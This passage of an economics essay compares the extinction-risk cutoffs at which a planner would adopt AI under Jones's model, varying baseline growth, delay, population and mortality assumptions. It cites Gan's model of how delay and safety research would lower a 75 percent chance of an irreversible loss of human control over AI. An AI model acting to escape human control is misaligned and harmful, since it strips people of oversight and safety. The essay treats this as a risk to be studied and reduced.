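The loss from waiting is also the lowest present risk at which waiting could be worthwhile. If AI carried a 1.6 percent risk today, a ten-year delay on the steady path would have to make AI completely safe just to break even.

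At higher risks, waiting has another benefit. In Jones's model the danger comes at the moment of adoption, so a ten-year delay postpones it by ten years. Extinction would destroy 341.7 units of welfare now but 281 in ten years. A 4 percent risk therefore lowers expected welfare by 13.7 units now but only 11.2 later, which offsets 2.4 of the 5.5 units lost by waiting. A fall in the risk from 4 to 2.9 percent would offset the rest.

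The baseline matters little here because AI soon closes the gaps between the paths. After ten years without growth, people are 18 percent poorer than on the steady path, but growth of 10 percent a year with AI makes up that loss in two years, and the levelling-off path's loss in about six months. If the planner gives up AI forever, nothing makes up the loss, and by 2100 people on the steady path are more than two and a half times as rich as people on the levelling-off path.

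Much longer delays begin to resemble giving up AI. A 50-year delay reduces welfare by 4.2 percent on the steady path, 5.6 percent on the levelling-off path and 7.7 percent with no growth. With log utility, even a ten-year delay reduces welfare by 6.6 percent on the steady path and 8.2 percent with no growth. The baseline growth path still changes the result much less than γ does.

Waiting can also lower the cutoff that applies at the end of the delay. Jones notes that once people can't reduce the risk any further, they face the original choice between using AI and refusing it. Growth during the delay makes them richer, so they have less to gain from AI and more to lose. In ten years, the cutoff falls from 4.9 to 4.0 percent on the steady path and from 8.3 to 7.9 percent on the levelling-off path. With no growth, it stays at 12.2 percent.

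#### What a delay buys

The safety gained by delaying AI is far less certain than the losses from the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger AI and doing safety research. Its numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control.

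In one alternative, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, reaching each level of capability at most a year late. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so the same research on stronger AI takes a smaller share and leaves more for safety. The chance of losing control falls to 8 percent, even when safety research is barely productive enough to keep the plan within its limits on risk and delay.

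In Jones's model, a one-year delay lowers welfare by about 0.2 percent, with or without baseline growth. A reduction in risk anywhere near as large as Gan's would justify the delay on any growth path. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, as Gan stresses, and the 75 percent figure is a worked example.

Whether the planner uses AI after the pause could still depend on the baseline growth path. If losing control meant extinction, a remaining risk of 8 percent would be slightly below the cutoff for using AI on the levelling-off path and well above it on the other two. The planner would approve the pause on all three paths, but would then use AI only on the levelling-off path, where the alternative is near-stagnation.

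### If AI also changes how many people there are

Income levels off on the levelling-off path because the population shrinks, but the calculations so far discount welfare at 2 percent with and without AI. That is right if the planner cares about average welfare, or if AI has no effect on population. If the planner cares about total welfare and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year with and without AI, the discount rate R rises to 3 percent in both cases, and the cutoff on the levelling-off path hardly changes, at 8.0 percent.

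The cutoff is very different, at 39 percent, if the population shrinks only in the future without AI. R is then 3 percent without AI and 2 percent with it. Welfare without AI is 7/0.03 minus a shortfall of 25.7, or 207.6, so the cutoff is 1 − 207.6/341.7.

Almost all of this jump comes from the shrinking population rather than from lower incomes. If incomes stayed on the steady path while the population shrank, the cutoff would still be 38 percent. For each person alive today, a constant population provides 50 discounted years of life, while a population that shrinks 1 percent a year provides 33. Refusing AI would therefore eliminate a third of discounted future life-years, even if incomes were unaffected.

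The ethical assumption is that a larger population is better in proportion to its size. A year of life lost because someone was never born counts as much as a year lost to death. A planner who maximises average welfare would reject this, and one who cares only about people already alive would give no weight to missing births.

The factual assumptions are also demanding. Without AI, the population has to start shrinking now and never recover. AI has to prevent the decline by lengthening lives, leading people to have more children, or creating machines whose welfare the planner counts like a person's. If the decline starts in 60 years, roughly when the UN expects it, the cutoff on the steady path is 15 percent instead of 38.

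AI could instead reduce births. If the population shrank 1 percent a year only in the world with AI, this planner would refuse even a perfectly safe AI, because 10 percent growth would not compensate for the smaller population.

Houlden points out that in Jones's simple model, extra population growth directly offsets extinction risk. A forum post, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tries to weaken this effect by giving each additional person less weight. It compares population growth of 1 percent without AI and 2 percent with an AI that also delivers infinite consumption. The planner accepts a 52 percent extinction risk when everyone counts equally, 36 percent when welfare depends on the logarithm of population, and 8 percent when the weight on additional people falls faster still.

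The last two figures are fragile because the logarithmic version sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive today have no weight. The large spread is still a good reason for modellers to report results with and without population changes.

### Growth compared with other assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the steady path with γ = 2.

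| Change | Cutoff, percent |
|---|---|
| γ = 3 | 1.9 |
| No change | 4.9 |
| Slowdown path | 5.9 |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 7.1 |
| Levelling-off path | 8.3 |
| No growth without AI | 12.2 |
| γ = 1.25 | 17.3 |
| AI halves the death rate | 29.0 |
| Log utility | 36.4 |
| AI prevents a population decline of 1 percent a year | 37.6 |

Changing from log utility to γ = 2 divides the cutoff by about seven, while changing from the steady growth path to the one that levels off multiplies it by only 1.7.

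Halving the death rate multiplies the cutoff by six, and switching to the levelling-off path then raises it only from 29 to 31.6 percent. Part of the mortality effect also comes from a larger population, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed and fewer deaths make the population grow faster. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, the population also doubles, so a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

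Longer lives can justify large risks even if future generations don't count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Using it would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

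Income could enter Bostrom's formula by making each year of life better. On Jones's scale at γ = 2, even unlimited consumption raises the welfare from a year of life only from 6 to 7. That would raise the 33 percent limit to 43 percent and the 97 percent limit by less than one percentage point.

In most of Bostrom's examples, the best delay before superintelligence is at most a few years, because people die while they wait. The best delay therefore depends on how fast medicine would improve without superintelligence. If other research were about to cut age-related decline by 90 percent, people would face no more risk of death over a 50-year wait than they now face in less than 10 years. A modeller who expects AI to extend life should therefore put at least as much effort into projecting mortality without transformative AI as into projecting income without it.

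### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation changes the baseline growth rate while holding AI growth at 10 percent, but both rates depend partly on the same facts about research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas make further automation possible. If ideas are getting harder to find, machines doing research will face the same difficulty as people.

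If this difficulty puts the economy on the levelling-off path without AI and also limits growth with AI to 5 percent, the cutoff is 6.6 percent instead of 8.3. Lowering only the baseline therefore exaggerates the case for AI. The adjustment should be smaller if growth fades mainly because there are fewer researchers, since machines could replace the missing people.

Another shared uncertainty is how easily the economy can work around tasks that machines do badly. Jones and Tonetti expect unlimited productivity in cognitive tasks to raise output by 18 percent, but output would more than triple if one task could substitute for another much more easily. The ease of substitution also affects how much ordinary automation contributes to the baseline.

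The gains may also arrive later than the danger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that the tasks machines can't yet do will delay faster growth, but the risks may come sooner, since an AI that is superhuman at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology lab. If people face the extinction risk immediately but growth stays on the baseline for 20 years before rising to 10 percent, the cutoff falls from 4.9 to 2.3 percent on the steady path and from 8.3 to 5.3 percent on the levelling-off path. The baseline then matters more, because growth follows it for 20 years even if the planner chooses AI.

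Jones's model also assumes that the world without AI is perfectly safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute. If other technologies carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year and AI removed that risk, the cutoff on the steady path would almost double, to 9.6 percent. If AI left the risk unchanged, the cutoff would be 5.0 percent. A small background risk can therefore change the cutoff more than the choice between the steady and levelling-off paths does, but only if AI would reduce that risk.

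The planner in this model can't pay to make AI safer, either. In the paper on safety spending, Jones notes that people who value their lives at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile even if future generations don't count.

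Spending of that size would barely reduce the benefits of AI. At γ = 2, a permanent 1 percent cut in consumption lowers welfare with AI by less than 0.1 units out of 341.7. The planner would reject AI with a 6 percent risk on the steady and slowdown paths but accept it on the levelling-off path. If the spending lowered that risk to 4 percent, the planner would use AI on all three paths.
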